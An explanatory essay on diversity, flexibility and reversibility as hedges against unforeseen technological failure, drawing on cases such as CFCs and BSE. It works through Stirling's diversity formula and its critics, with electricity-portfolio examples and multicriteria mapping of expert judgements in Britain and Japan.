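# Technological diversity, flexibility and reversibility as hedges against ignorance

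## What ignorance means and how one can hedge against it

Technological diversity, flexibility and reversibility are three ways of limiting the damage from technological failures that nobody foresaw. Diversity spreads a society's commitments over several dissimilar technologies, so the society loses less when one of them fails. Flexibility keeps other courses of action open so that it can respond to the failure, and reversibility lets it undo its original decision and abandon the technology. All three are hedges because they usually give up some performance in the years when nothing fails, most often efficiency or scale, to limit the loss if something does. Energy planners, environmental regulators, engineers and the designers of nuclear waste repositories have all used them in some form.

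The case for hedging against ignorance starts from the fact that risk assessment, the usual method for judging whether a technology is safe enough, can miss harms nobody has thought of. Industry began making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s. They were relatively inert and, by the ordinary tests, less hazardous than the chemicals they replaced. In 1974 scientists proposed a mechanism by which CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Until then, according to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), people had not recognised even the possibility of an ozone hole, let alone its likelihood. A chemist who assessed CFCs correctly by the standards of 1950 could still have missed their most important effect.

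### Four states of knowledge

Andy Stirling, a researcher in science policy at the University of Sussex, sorts such situations into four states of knowledge. According to *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, the states differ in how much people know about the possible outcomes and about the likelihood of each. In *Towards Innovation Democracy?* (2014), he matches the states to particular technologies.

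Under risk, people can list every outcome that matters and have good grounds for giving each a probability. A city with long records of traffic accidents comes close, because the hazard is familiar, frequent and slow to change. Under uncertainty, people can still list every outcome but lack good grounds for the probabilities. Regulators of a new nanomaterial may be able to list the ways it could do harm but have no record from which to estimate how often it will. Under ambiguity, people disagree about what the outcomes mean, how to sort them into benefits and harms, or which of them deserve attention. Two sides in a dispute over farming methods may accept the same forecast of crop yields but disagree about whether farmers' dependence on a few seed companies is a harm. Under ignorance, some possible outcomes are missing from the list, so nobody can assign them a probability. The standard example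 is CFCs before 1974, and another is bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) in its early years.

A little notation makes the differences easier to see. At its core, a risk assessment lists $n$ outcomes, gives each one a probability $p$ and a value $v$ (negative for harms), and adds up the products:

$$E = p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \dots + p_nv_n$$

Under uncertainty, the assessor has no good basis for the $p$'s. Under ambiguity, people dispute the $v$'s or what should count as a separate outcome. Under ignorance, $n$ is too small. An outcome that nobody thought of adds nothing to the sum, as if its probability were zero, and the total looks as precise as it would if the list were complete. Ignorance is therefore harder to deal with than uncertainty, where the assessor at least knows that a probability is missing.

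Definitions of ignorance differ slightly. *Back to WHAT?*, a paper on research ethics during the Covid-19 pandemic, reserves the term for cases where people don't know all the possible outcomes and also lack probabilities for the ones they do know. That seems too strict for technology. A refrigerator maker could have known well how likely a coolant was to burn or poison someone and still have been ignorant of its effect on ozone. The European Food Safety Authority's "unquantified uncertainties" are not ignorance in either sense. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* describes them as uncertainties that assessors have identified as relevant but cannot include in their overall figure. They still appear in the assessment, so readers can take them into account.

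Some Bayesians argue that probability can represent even ignorance, since one can always hold some degree of belief that "something else" will happen. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarizes a paper in which Dominic Roser similarly argues that policy-makers almost always have subjective probabilities and should use the best available, however weak their grounds.

### Why better forecasting leaves a remainder

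Most forecasting improves estimates of how probable already identified outcomes are. Research can also identify new outcomes, as it did for CFCs in 1974. *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), the volume of case histories that includes the agency's twelve lessons, calls for more research and long-term monitoring as the remedy for ignorance. But Stirling sees no guarantee that further research will reduce ignorance, because learning more about a subject often reveals more that one does not know.

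The two positions are closer than they look. Research removes particular pieces of ignorance and should not be reduced, but it cannot show that none remains. No test can show that a list of possible outcomes is complete, and the CFC case suggests that extending one takes a good deal of luck, since scientists discovered the ozone loss over Antarctica during curiosity-driven work for another purpose. Some effects also take so long to appear that no affordable study would have caught them in time. Doctors gave the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilboestrol (DES) to pregnant women, and the harm appeared in the next generation. With asbestos and CFCs, the delay between exposure and effect was so long that decades of further damage were already unavoidable by the time anyone could have acted.

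Not every failure to know counts as ignorance, because sometimes people have asked the question but not yet answered it. Officials in the United Kingdom identified BSE in cattle in 1986 and then cited the absence of evidence as reassurance, but research on whether cows passed the disease to their calves did not begin until 1989. It eventually showed that they did. The European Environment Agency separates "institutional ignorance", where the relevant information exists somewhere in society but has not reached decision-makers, from "societal ignorance", where nobody has it. Better communication can remedy institutional ignorance. For societal ignorance, the agency recommends research together with greater diversity, adaptability and flexibility in the choice of technologies.

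One can prepare for a failure without knowing what it will be, because much of what determines the size of a loss is unrelated to its cause. If a country gets a share $s$ of its electricity from one technology and that technology stops working entirely, the country loses at most $s$ of its supply, whether the reason is a cracked component, a new disease among the operators or something no one has yet imagined. This holds only if the other technologies do not have the same flaw. It also applies only to the lost supply, since the harm a technology does to its surroundings may not be proportional to its share.

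It is often easier to judge how long harm of that sort would last than what it would be. The agency points out that enough was known about CFCs from the outset to see that they were new, persisted in the environment and would spread everywhere. A regulator could have concluded from these facts alone that any problem they caused would take many years to go away. The agency expects that screening out persistent and accumulating chemicals would make future surprises smaller. That is plausible, but screening has a drawback that is easy to overlook in hindsight. CFCs persisted because they were inert, which was also a large part of what made them safe to have in a kitchen. A rule strict enough to exclude them would also have excluded any persistent substances that have turned out to be harmless.

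### Three hedges in one electricity system

Diversity, flexibility and reversibility can each exist without the others, though the literature often treats them as a single virtue. For instance, Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, reports that writers on precaution and sustainability value a diverse set of technologies as a "resource pool" that provides flexibility and resilience in the face of ignorance. A diverse set often does provide both.

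Suppose a country needs 10 gigawatts of electricity and buys 2.5 gigawatts each from nuclear, coal, gas and hydroelectric plants. The plants all run at full capacity, under forty-year contracts that the government cannot leave. Inspectors then find a defect common to all the reactors and shut them down. Because the country diversified, it loses 2.5 gigawatts when it might have lost all 10. But it has no spare capacity to make up the difference, and it continues to pay for the reactors.

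Suppose the same country instead builds all 10 gigawatts as gas turbines of a single model, again under contracts that it cannot leave. The turbines can burn oil if the gas supply fails, and operators can raise or lower their output within minutes. This system is flexible, in that a range of actions remains open after the choice. But it is hardly diverse, so a flaw in the turbine blades would black out the whole country.

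A government could supply all its country's electricity by leasing 10 gigawatts of identical diesel generators by the month, each limited to one fuel and one level of output. If doctors then discovered that the exhaust was far more dangerous than anyone had thought, the government could return the generators within weeks and owe almost nothing. Few power systems would be easier to reverse, but the country would have no electricity because nothing else would be ready to replace the generators.

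Strictly speaking, reversibility is a special case of flexibility, since withdrawal is one of the actions a government may have kept open. The two are treated separately because switching fuel or adjusting output continues the original commitment, while withdrawal ends it and faces different obstacles. Contracts, sunk costs and dependent industries can make leaving a technology very expensive, even where day-to-day operation is highly flexible. This condition is known as lock-in.

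Diversity also differs from flexibility and reversibility in timing, and this difference matters more than their overlap. Diversity limits the loss before a failure happens by reducing how much is exposed to it, so it works even if nobody notices the problem. Flexibility and reversibility help only after somebody has detected the problem and decided to act, which makes them weak against harms that stay hidden for decades. Reversing a decision also may not reverse its effects. A government can order factories to stop making CFCs, but it cannot recover what they have already released. David Collingridge, a theorist of the control of technology, centred his work on how quickly people can detect and correct such mistakes, and at what cost.

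Emergency plans are still needed. *A future of surprises*, a chapter on environmental policy, draws a related distinction between precautionary policies, which limit harmful surprises, and adaptive policies, which help nature and society adjust. It adds that reactive policies must be available, since some extreme events will happen despite both.

### Where the argument comes from

Harvey Brooks, an American physicist and science policy adviser, brought surprise into the study of technology in his contribution to Clark and Munn's *Sustainable Development of the Biosphere* (1986), a collection from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. He distinguished unexpected single events, sharp breaks in long-term trends, and the sudden arrival of new information in political debate. The 1974 warning about CFCs was a surprise of the third kind, since the chemistry had been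 going on for decades before people learned of it. In an essay for the journal *Zygon*, Brooks also explained why irreversibility worried him. Technology allows one generation to commit later ones to conditions they might not like, and a wrong guess could now be catastrophic worldwide, whereas earlier mistakes, such as the ruin of farmland around the Mediterranean, had stayed regional.

By 1994 diversity had become the main reason offered for continued government intervention in the United Kingdom's electricity industry, and a government review of nuclear power was approaching. Yet there was no formal account of what diversity was or how much performance was worth giving up for it. In *Diversity and ignorance in electricity supply investment*, subtitled "addressing the solution rather than the problem", Stirling argued that diversification is a better answer to uncertainty and ignorance than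 probabilistic methods are. Probabilistic methods require planners to characterize the threats, some of which they don't know about under ignorance, whereas diversification requires them to characterize the options, which they can inspect. In a pilot exercise, Stirling tried an index of diversity from information theory on the British electricity mix, and he called the results provisional. He later replaced the index with a formula that also counts how different the options are from one another.

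The argument about what information each method needs is strong, but it does not show that diversified electricity systems have in fact done better, which is an empirical question. Stirling has also acknowledged how easily people can abuse the idea. If nobody can name the failure, nobody can show that a given technology would not help against it. In 2014 he warned that "we must do everything" had become a way for powerful interests to defend proposals they could not otherwise justify.

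*Late lessons from early warnings* brought the idea into official policy advice. The book covers fourteen hazards, including asbestos, CFCs, BSE and overfishing, and its editors drew twelve lessons from them. In the seventh, they urge governments to compare a range of alternatives and to promote "more robust, diverse and adaptable technologies", so as to minimize the damage from surprises and get the most from innovation. That lesson does not mention reversibility, though the editors cover it at some length in their discussion of ignorance. Stirling was one of the editors, and the framework for the lessons came from a project that included his earlier work, so the recommendation should not count as independent support for his view.

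The case histories need some care as evidence. Harremoës and colleagues chose hazards that were already well known and asked experts on each to date the early warnings and trace how officials responded. These cases can establish that ignorance of the CFC kind occurs, and they can show how harm builds up and how long it continues after a warning. Because the book leaves out technologies that proved harmless, we cannot use it to estimate how often new technologies produce nasty surprises or how many early warnings were false alarms. It also has no comparison group of industries that diversified and fared better. It offers even less evidence on whether hedging would have been worth the cost, since the editors concede that the case authors found the question of costs and benefits the hardest to answer.

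Many of the cases are not really about ignorance, either. The first credible warning about asbestos, for example, came in 1898. In many of the histories, adequate information was available well before regulators took decisive action, and the preface suggests that a lack of political will mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. Diverse or reversible technologies might have helped there too, by making it easier for governments to act on warnings, but that is a separate argument from the one about failures that nobody can foresee. The book's clearest examples of such failures are CFCs, DES and tributyltin, a compound in ships' paint that accumulated in top predators, which nobody had envisaged.

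## Measuring diversity by variety, balance and disparity

Planners who want a diverse mix need a way to tell which of two mixes is more diverse. Stirling's early index, borrowed from information theory, measured only part of this. In *A General Framework for Analyzing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) surveyed how ecologists, economists, archaeologists and others use the word and reduced diversity to three properties. Variety is the number of kinds of thing in the mix, balance is how even their shares are, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. Increasing any one of these while the other two stay fixed increases diversity, but none of them is diversity on its own.

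Variety is a misleading measure when the options are nearly the same. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species spread across insects, reptiles and mammals. Similarly, Stirling argues that an electricity system with equal amounts of lignite, brown coal, oil and gas is less diverse than one with equal amounts of coal, nuclear and renewable energy, even though it has four sources rather than three. (Lignite is ordinarily another name for brown coal, so the list may include one fuel twice.) Balance has the same weakness, since a country could split its supply evenly between two grades of coal. Disparity is misleading when one option dominates. A system that gets 90 per cent of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than an even split among three more similar sources.

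The properties also depend on one another, because counting kinds requires deciding how different two things must be to count as separate kinds. "Renewable energy" can be a single category, or it can be split into wind, solar, hydro, tidal, biomass and landfill gas. In the 1998 working paper *On the Economics and Analysis of Diversity*, Stirling also considered the size of the system as a possible further property, but rejected it because electricity has no natural unit that corresponds to the individual animal in ecology.

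### What the older indices leave out

The simplest index counts categories and ignores everything else. Two more elaborate ones use the share $p_i$ of each option:

$$\text{Shannon} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{Simpson} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

The Shannon index, which Britain's trade department adopted for energy policy in the 1990s, rises as the number of options grows or their shares become more even. The Simpson index is the chance that two units of output picked at random come from the same source, so it falls as diversity rises. Economists call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and US regulators use it to judge how concentrated a market is.

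Both indices combine variety with balance, but they weight the two differently. The ecologist M. O. Hill showed in 1973 that they belong to one family:

$$N_a = \left(\sum_i p_i^a\right)^{1/(1-a)}$$

Each member gives an "effective number" of options, the number of equally sized options that would be just as diverse. Setting $a$ to 0 gives the plain count, letting it approach 1 gives the exponential of the Shannon index, and setting it to 2 gives the reciprocal of the Simpson index. Small options matter less as $a$ increases.

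The choice of $a$ can reverse a ranking. A mix of three options in equal shares has an effective number of 3 whatever the value of $a$. A mix of five options, with one at 60 per cent and the others at 10 per cent each, scores 5 on the plain count, 3.4 on the Shannon version and 2.5 on the Simpson version. The five-option mix is therefore more diverse than the even mix on the first two measures and less diverse on the third. Stirling complains that analysts rarely examine the weighting that produces this difference.

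None of these indices includes disparity. Stirling compares two electricity systems with identical shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. One consists of deep-mined hard coal, open-cast hard coal and brown coal, and the other of coal, nuclear and wind. Both have a Shannon score of 0.80.

The economist Martin Weitzman went to the opposite extreme with an index for deciding which species to conserve. It adds up each species' distance from its nearest relative among the others and ignores abundance. Stirling points out that it therefore gives a market the same score whether four options share it evenly or one of them holds 99 per cent. The index also assumes that distances fit a branching family tree. That suits species, which descend from common ancestors, but is a poor fit for technologies, which borrow parts from one another.

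### Stirling's formula

Stirling's own measure uses all three properties:

$$D = \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the difference between options $i$ and $j$. To calculate $D$, one multiplies the difference between each pair of options by both their shares, counting each pair once, and adds up the results. Each difference is the straight-line distance between two options when their ratings on a list of attributes are treated as coordinates.

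Suppose a country uses coal, gas and wind. On a scale from 0 to 1, coal and gas differ by 0.2, and each differs from wind by 1. If each supplies a third of the electricity, then

$$D = (0.2 + 1 + 1)\times\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{3} = 0.244$$

If coal and gas supply 25 per cent each and wind supplies 50 per cent, then

$$D = 0.2(0.25)(0.25) + 1(0.25)(0.5) + 1(0.25)(0.5) = 0.263$$

The uneven mix scores higher because coal and gas are so alike that together they count as little more than one option. The highest-scoring mix of the three is very close to this one, with about 26 per cent each of coal and gas and 47 per cent wind.

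Now suppose an official splits the wind farms into two identical categories of 25 per cent each. The pair of wind categories adds nothing to $D$, and the four pairings of wind with coal or gas add $4 \times 0.0625 = 0.25$, the same as before, so $D$ stays at 0.263. The Shannon index would rise from 1.04 to 1.39, so a government that used it as a target could improve its score by reclassifying half its turbines.

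In a note to the paper, Stirling reports that a colleague told him, after the journal had accepted it, that the statistician C. R. Rao had derived the basic concept behind the formula in 1982. Many writers now call the measure Rao–Stirling diversity. Rao's version, quadratic entropy, counts each pair in both directions and so equals $2D$, the average difference between two units of output picked at random. Doubling every score does not affect rankings, but it makes published figures hard to compare. If differences are no larger than 1, $D$ cannot exceed 0.5, yet some authors report values above 0.8.

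Stirling generalizes $D$ by adding two exponents:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i<j} (d_{ij})^{\alpha}\,(p_i\,p_j)^{\beta}$$

Setting an exponent to 0 turns every term it governs into 1 and so removes that information from the sum. The four combinations of 0 and 1 give these results for the coal, gas and wind example:

| α | β | Property | What the sum measures | Equal thirds | 25% coal, 25% gas, 50% wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
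| 0 | 0 | Variety | Number of pairs | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | Balance | Half of (1 − Simpson) | 0.333 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0 | Disparity | Sum of the differences | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | Diversity | $D$ | 0.244 | 0.263 |

The separation is incomplete because adding options also tends to raise the balance and disparity scores. Values of α between 0 and 1 give disparity partial weight. In this example, the even mix ranks first if α is below about 0.35, and the mix with more wind ranks first above that. Stirling does not specify a correct value. He calls the formula a heuristic rather than an index because he wants people to vary such assumptions openly and see how much the result changes.

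### Ten criteria and the problem of equal shares

Stirling drew up ten criteria for a good measure of diversity and wrote that $D$ satisfies the first seven. The claim is nearly right.

| | Criterion | Does $D$ satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single option scores zero | Yes, because it forms no pairs |
| 2 | More options score higher, if their shares and differences are equal | Yes: with differences of 1, two options score 0.25, three 0.333 and four 0.375 |
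| 3 | More even shares score higher, for given variety and disparity | Only if all the differences are equal |
| 4 | Greater total disparity scores higher, for given variety and balance | Yes, if no pair becomes more alike |
| 5 | Identical options score zero | Yes |
| 6 | Any view of what counts as a difference is admissible | Yes |
| 7 | Dividing the same options into other categories leaves the score alone | Yes, if the parts of a divided category are identical |
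| 8 | The form is as simple as the other criteria allow | Probably, though this is a matter of judgement |
| 9 | Explicit weights govern how the three properties combine | Only with the added exponents |
| 10 | The measure can combine with other qualities of the system | Only within a larger formula that also includes performance |

Stirling takes the third criterion to mean that equal shares give maximum diversity, but the coal, gas and wind example contradicts this. He applies the condition of equal differences to the second criterion but not to the third.

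No other formula could have done better, because the third and seventh criteria contradict each other as he wrote them. Suppose a country has only coal and wind. Under the third criterion, the most diverse mix is half of each. Relabelling wind as two identical categories should change nothing under the seventh criterion, but under the third, the most diverse mix becomes equal thirds, or one-third coal and two-thirds wind. It makes more sense to restrict the third criterion than the seventh, since otherwise the most diverse mix would depend on how officials name things.

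A more uncomfortable case arises when one option lies between two others. Suppose planners rate three technologies on a single attribute, such as how centralized they are, and score them 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle option is 0.5 away from each of the others, which are 1 apart. Equal thirds give

$$D = (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)\times\tfrac{1}{9} = 0.222$$

whereas the two extremes alone, at half each, give 0.25. So dropping a technology altogether makes the system more diverse by this measure.

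Whether that is a defect depends on what the differences represent. Suppose a flaw starts in one of the technologies in use, with a chance proportional to its share, and $d_{ij}$ is the chance that a flaw starting in option $i$ does not affect option $j$. The average share of supply that survives is then exactly $2D$. An equal split between the two extremes keeps 50 per cent of supply on average, while equal thirds keep 44 per cent, because a flaw in the middle technology has an even chance of reaching each of its neighbours. On this reading, it is correct to discount the middle option as a partial duplicate, as $D$ does.

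But some flaws affect only one technology. Such a flaw removes a third of the supply in the evenly divided system and half in the two-option system, so dropping the middle option is a mistake in this case. Similarly, the mix with 50 per cent wind is safer against a flaw common to coal and gas but more exposed to a flaw in wind alone.

A planner who does not know which kind of flaw to expect can compromise by giving the middle technology a small share of supply. If that share is $m$ and the extremes divide the rest equally, then $D = (1 - m^2)/4$. A share of 10 per cent lowers $D$ only from 0.25 to 0.2475, and it keeps a third technology in working order. Giving near-duplicates large shares lowers $D$ much more than including them with small shares.

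### Criticism and later measures

Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, objected that the formula multiplies two factors and that "two factors cannot cover three concepts". One factor is disparity. The other, the product of the shares, mixes variety with balance, so one cannot tell from a change in the score which of them changed. As he notes, Stirling had concluded in 1998 that the Shannon index was the better way to combine variety and balance, yet $D$ combines them with a Simpson-type term.

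Leydesdorff proposed multiplying three separate numbers instead: the fraction of available categories in use, the Gini coefficient of the shares, and the average difference between categories. He tested this measure on the 2016 US patents of twenty cities. Boston and Rotterdam had tied at 0.80 on the Rao–Stirling measure, but Boston scored 0.49 and Rotterdam 0.15 on the new one. Shanghai and Beijing rose to the top, which he found more plausible.

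The new measure has a serious flaw because it uses the Gini coefficient, which is zero when shares are equal and rises as they become more unequal. Leydesdorff's formula, as printed, would give equal thirds of coal, nuclear and wind a score of zero, and a system with 90 per cent coal a score well above zero. Using one minus the coefficient would fix this. The patent comparison also gives the measure little support, because its ranking of the cities was almost identical to a ranking by the number of patent classes in use (a correlation of 0.997). Leydesdorff claimed only that the measure was another indicator. His complaint about $D$ still holds, and the simplest response is to report variety, balance and disparity alongside $D$.

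Other researchers have kept the pairwise differences and made the scores easier to interpret. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, notes that Rao's measure belongs to a broader family that extends Hill's effective numbers to options with something in common. If differences run from 0 to 1, the effective number that corresponds to $D$ is $1/(1 - 2D)$. The mix with 50 per cent wind is then equivalent to 2.1 completely different options in equal shares, which is probably more useful to a minister than a $D$ of 0.263. Equal thirds are equivalent to just under 2 such options.

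van Dam also found a problem with using pairs at all. He imagines three equally large industries, each of which employs three occupations. In one case, all three industries share a single occupation. In another, each pair of industries shares a different occupation. Any two industries are equally similar in both cases, so $D$ is 4/15 in both. He therefore divides the diversity of occupations in the whole economy by the average diversity within an industry. This gives 2.08 effective industries when all three share one occupation and 1.89 when each pair shares a different one, because the latter economy has only six occupations in total and the former has seven.

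Someone hedging against failure would want the reverse of this ranking. Suppose an industry stops whenever one of its occupations becomes unavailable, and every occupation is equally likely to become unavailable. The expected number of stopped industries is the same in both cases. But where all three industries share an occupation, losing it would stop the whole economy, while in the other case no single loss could stop more than two industries. Van Dam was measuring diversity, and a more diverse economy can be more exposed to a common failure.

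Van Dam's method does separate variety, balance and disparity cleanly. It expresses diversity as the number of options multiplied by a balance factor and a disparity factor, each no greater than 1. He applied it to US census data from 1850 to 2010. The number of industries barely changed, but workers spread more evenly among them, so the effective number of industries, ignoring overlap, rose from about 10 to about 80 in 1960 and then fell. Over time, the industries also became more similar in the occupations they employed. Once he discounted for that overlap, the effective number fell from about 10 in 1850 to about 4 in 2000. He adds that comparing industries by some other feature might have shown diversity rising.

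### Attributes nobody listed

Every measure that includes disparity depends on how the analyst chooses and weights the attributes used to compare options. Stirling calls disparity "intrinsically qualitative, subjective and context-dependent". In his illustration for British electricity, he scores 29 generating options on twenty attributes and gives each attribute a weight. Being centralized has a weight of 48, burning fossil fuel 24, and relying on nuclear engineering 12. He presents these numbers as one hypothetical perspective, and somebody with different concerns could reasonably choose others.

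People can debate the listed attributes and their weights, but an unforeseen failure may well affect options that share an attribute nobody has thought of. In Stirling's table, rooftop solar is the only option that scores on semiconductor engineering, yet electronic controllers also run gas turbines and wind farms, which the table places far apart. If a fault in one widely used controller stopped both, the mix of 25 per cent coal, 25 per cent gas and 50 per cent wind would lose three-quarters of its supply. An equal split between the three would lose two-thirds, although $D$ ranks it lower.

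This weakens the main argument for diversification as an answer to ignorance, which was that planners can inspect their options even when they cannot list the threats. Planners inspect those options for the properties they already believe are important. In 1950, an engineer choosing a range of coolants would have compared their boiling points, flammability and toxicity. Choosing two CFCs with different boiling points might have seemed to add a little diversity, but both would have destroyed ozone.

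The usual defence is that options which differ in many known respects will probably differ in unknown ones too. A coal plant and a wind farm have different fuels, suppliers, sites and physical principles, so they are less likely to share a flaw than two coal plants are. This seems right as a rule of thumb, and it is a reason to prefer long lists of attributes to short ones. But it is an assumption about how failures spread, and no calculation of $D$ can test it. Recalculating $D$ with different attributes and weights will reveal a mix that looks diverse only from one point of view, but it can only use attributes that somebody has already named.

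## Weighing diversity against performance

$D$ does not measure how good the options are. A government that maximized it would give a large share to any sufficiently unusual technology, however expensive or dirty. Stirling notes that deliberate diversification means choosing options one would otherwise rate lower. A planner therefore has to decide how much performance to give up for diversity.

### One sum for performance and diversity

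Stirling puts the two into a single formula for the value of a whole portfolio:

$$V = \sum_i\sum_c w_c\,s_{ic}\,p_i \;+\; \delta\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j\,\iota_{ij}$$

The first part is performance. Each option $i$ has a score $s_{ic}$ on each criterion $c$, such as cost or public health, and $w_c$ is the weight of that criterion. Each option counts in proportion to its share $p_i$. The second part is $D$ with two additions. The coefficient $\delta$ (delta) sets how much performance a unit of diversity is worth. The interaction term $\iota_{ij}$ (iota) is 1 if two options have no effect on each other, slightly more if they work well together and slightly less if they interfere with each other.

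With only two options and no interaction, one can find the best mix by hand. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be their overall scores, and let $p$ be the share of the better one:

$$V = s_1p + s_2(1-p) + \delta d\,p(1-p)$$

The value is highest where a small change in $p$ makes no difference to it, which is where $s_1 - s_2 + \delta d(1-2p) = 0$. So

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s_1-s_2}{2\delta d}$$

If this exceeds 1, the better option supplies everything. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and a difference $d$ of 1, the weaker option contributes only when $\delta$ is greater than 0.3.

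| δ | Share of the better option | Performance | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 100% | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.840 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.795 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.765 | 0.248 |

The first steps away from a single technology add the most diversity per unit of performance lost. Reducing the stronger option's share from 100 to 80 per cent lowers performance by 0.06 and adds 0.16 to $D$. Reducing it from 65 to 55 per cent lowers performance by 0.03 and adds only 0.02. Diversification is harder to justify when the options are similar. If the two differed by 0.5, $\delta$ would have to exceed 0.6 before the weaker one entered the mix.

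Stirling has a computer find the best mix at each value of $\delta$ from zero upwards, without proposing a correct value. This gives a series of portfolios running from the best performing to the most diverse. He reads a low $\delta$ as confidence in the scores and a high one as a strong interest in the benefits of diversity. In *Multicriteria diversity analysis*, Stirling (2010) argues that diversity is more than a way to secure energy supplies, and in earlier work he also credits it with encouraging innovation, reducing lock-in and accommodating people whose values conflict. Someone could therefore choose a high $\delta$ for reasons other than protection from ignorance.

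The interaction term is the weakest part of the formula. Suppose a system with both wind and gas is cheaper to run because gas turbines can start quickly when the wind drops. A planner with no interest in diversity would still want that saving, but setting $\delta$ to zero removes the interaction along with $D$. Multiplying by $d_{ij}$ also means that even a strong interaction between two similar options adds little to the total. Operating savings would fit better in the performance part of the sum.

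### Multicriteria mapping

The scores and weights come from interviews. In multicriteria mapping, each participant appraises the options by criteria they choose, and the interviewers compare the rankings without averaging them into one. *Electricity System Diversity in the UK and Japan* (Yoshizawa, Stirling and Suzuki, 2009) explains the method through one specialist's appraisal of British electricity.

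She started with the three options the interviewers gave her, nuclear power, coal and wind, and added gas because Britain relied on it heavily. Next she chose her criteria: worker safety, public health, climate change and the cost of electricity. She also limited the worst accident she would accept to £15 billion in damage or 10,000 deaths among the public. This limit was a matter of principle, so she did not trade it off against the other criteria.

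In the third stage, she gave each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score out of 10 on each criterion. The two scores could differ because the facts were uncertain or because the option's performance depended on circumstances. She judged that only nuclear power could cause an accident beyond her limit, so she ruled it out.

In the last stage, participants weight each criterion by how much the gap between its best and worst scores matters compared with the gaps on other criteria. They do not weigh "safety" against "cost" in general, because a tiny improvement in safety may matter less than a huge saving. The specialist's worker safety scores ran only from 4 to 6, so she gave that criterion 10 points. She gave climate change 12, public health 20 and cost 40.

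To combine the scores, the software counts the lowest score on each criterion as 0 and the highest as 1, and then takes the weighted average. On the optimistic scores, gas comes to

$$\frac{10(1) + 20(0.83) + 12(0.44) + 40(1)}{82} = 0.88$$

The same arithmetic gives the other totals:

| | Worker safety | Public health | Climate change | Cost | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 10 | 20 | 12 | 40 | |
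| Gas | 5–6 | 7–8 | 3–5 | 7–8 | 0.58–0.88 |
| Wind | 5–6 | 8–9 | 9–10 | 5–7 | 0.39–0.84 |
| Coal | 4–5 | 4–5 | 1–3 | 6–7 | 0.20–0.50 |
| Nuclear | 5–6 | 3–8 | 9–10 | 5–6 | Ruled out (otherwise 0.19–0.63) |

Gas comes first and wind second, though their ranges overlap so much that wind could easily be better. The specialist then tested her own judgements. Without her accident limit, nuclear power would overlap with coal and come third. On the optimistic scores, it could overtake gas only if she gave climate change a weight above 48, four times the one she chose.

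A high enough $\delta$ can bring a poorly performing option into the portfolio, but no value of $\delta$ can bring in one that the participant has excluded on principle. Such exclusions may therefore reduce the participant's protection against ignorance, though the method at least makes that loss visible.

The ranges of the scores matter as much as the weights. Suppose the specialist had only gas and wind to choose from, with $d$ and $\delta$ both equal to 1. Using the midpoint of each range, the formula gives gas a 56 per cent share. Pessimistic scores for gas and optimistic ones for wind reduce that share to 37 per cent, and the opposite combination raises it to 74 per cent. All three mixes are consistent with what she told the interviewers.

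### Nine experts in Britain and Japan

Yoshizawa and colleagues tried the full method on nine energy experts, four in the United Kingdom and five in Japan, in late 2007. The group included academics, heads of research institutes, a senior executive at a British utility and an official in a Japanese ministry. The researchers supplied a standard list of generating options and some data on costs, emissions and other matters, all of which the experts could change. After each expert had scored and weighted the options, a program calculated the best mix for many values of $\delta$, within limits the expert set on how much each option could supply. Each interview took one to three hours.

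The results varied widely. With no weight on diversity, the utility executive's best mix was 95 per cent nuclear power and 5 per cent fuel cells, which Yoshizawa and colleagues concede is unrealistic. Solar panels dominated the mixes for the director of a private Japanese institute at every value of $\delta$. The ministry official set limits that added up to barely more than the whole supply, so they largely fixed the mix whatever the value of $\delta$.

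To save time, the researchers used the performance scores to calculate how different the options were, instead of asking about this separately. They compared how much each criterion contributed to an option's total. Two options with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses therefore counted as alike, even if they had no fuel or machinery in common. The experts could add other attributes but seldom did.

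For most of the experts, the sharpest division on this measure was between conventional and renewable sources. The exceptions included hydroelectric power, which fell among the conventional sources in the scores of three of the Japanese experts. For all nine experts, the differences among renewables were at least as large as those among coal, oil and gas. Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that statistics with a category for each fossil fuel but only one for all renewables seriously understate the diversity that renewables provide.

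That conclusion is plausible on physical grounds alone, since a dam and a solar panel have little in common. The agreement among all nine experts adds less support than it appears to, because they all started with the same list and the same data. For hedging, it would be more useful to know whether renewables share causes of failure, which performance scores do not measure.

The experts found some of the portfolios odd. Two in Japan asked why liquefied natural gas disappeared at high values of $\delta$, since they thought of it as quite unlike oil. In a British economist's mixes, wind and tidal stream power dropped out as the weight on diversity rose, although they were two of the better performers, because wave, geothermal and solar power differed from the conventional sources in the same ways but to a greater degree.

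Yoshizawa and colleagues blame the problem on the short list of attributes and expect a longer one to solve it. A longer list would help, but $D$ also penalizes options that lie between others, such as the middle of the three technologies on the scale of centralization. The pilot may have made this worse, because its appendix describes a program that squares the distance between options. With squared distances, giving the middle technology a 10 per cent share would lower $D$ by 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent with unsquared distances.

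A statistical comparison clearly separated the portfolios of British experts, who leaned towards gas and wind, from those of Japanese experts, who leaned towards coal, nuclear and hydroelectric power. Differences in resources and institutions may explain much of this. Labelling may also contribute, since the comparison treats gas burned in combined-cycle plants and liquefied natural gas as different options.

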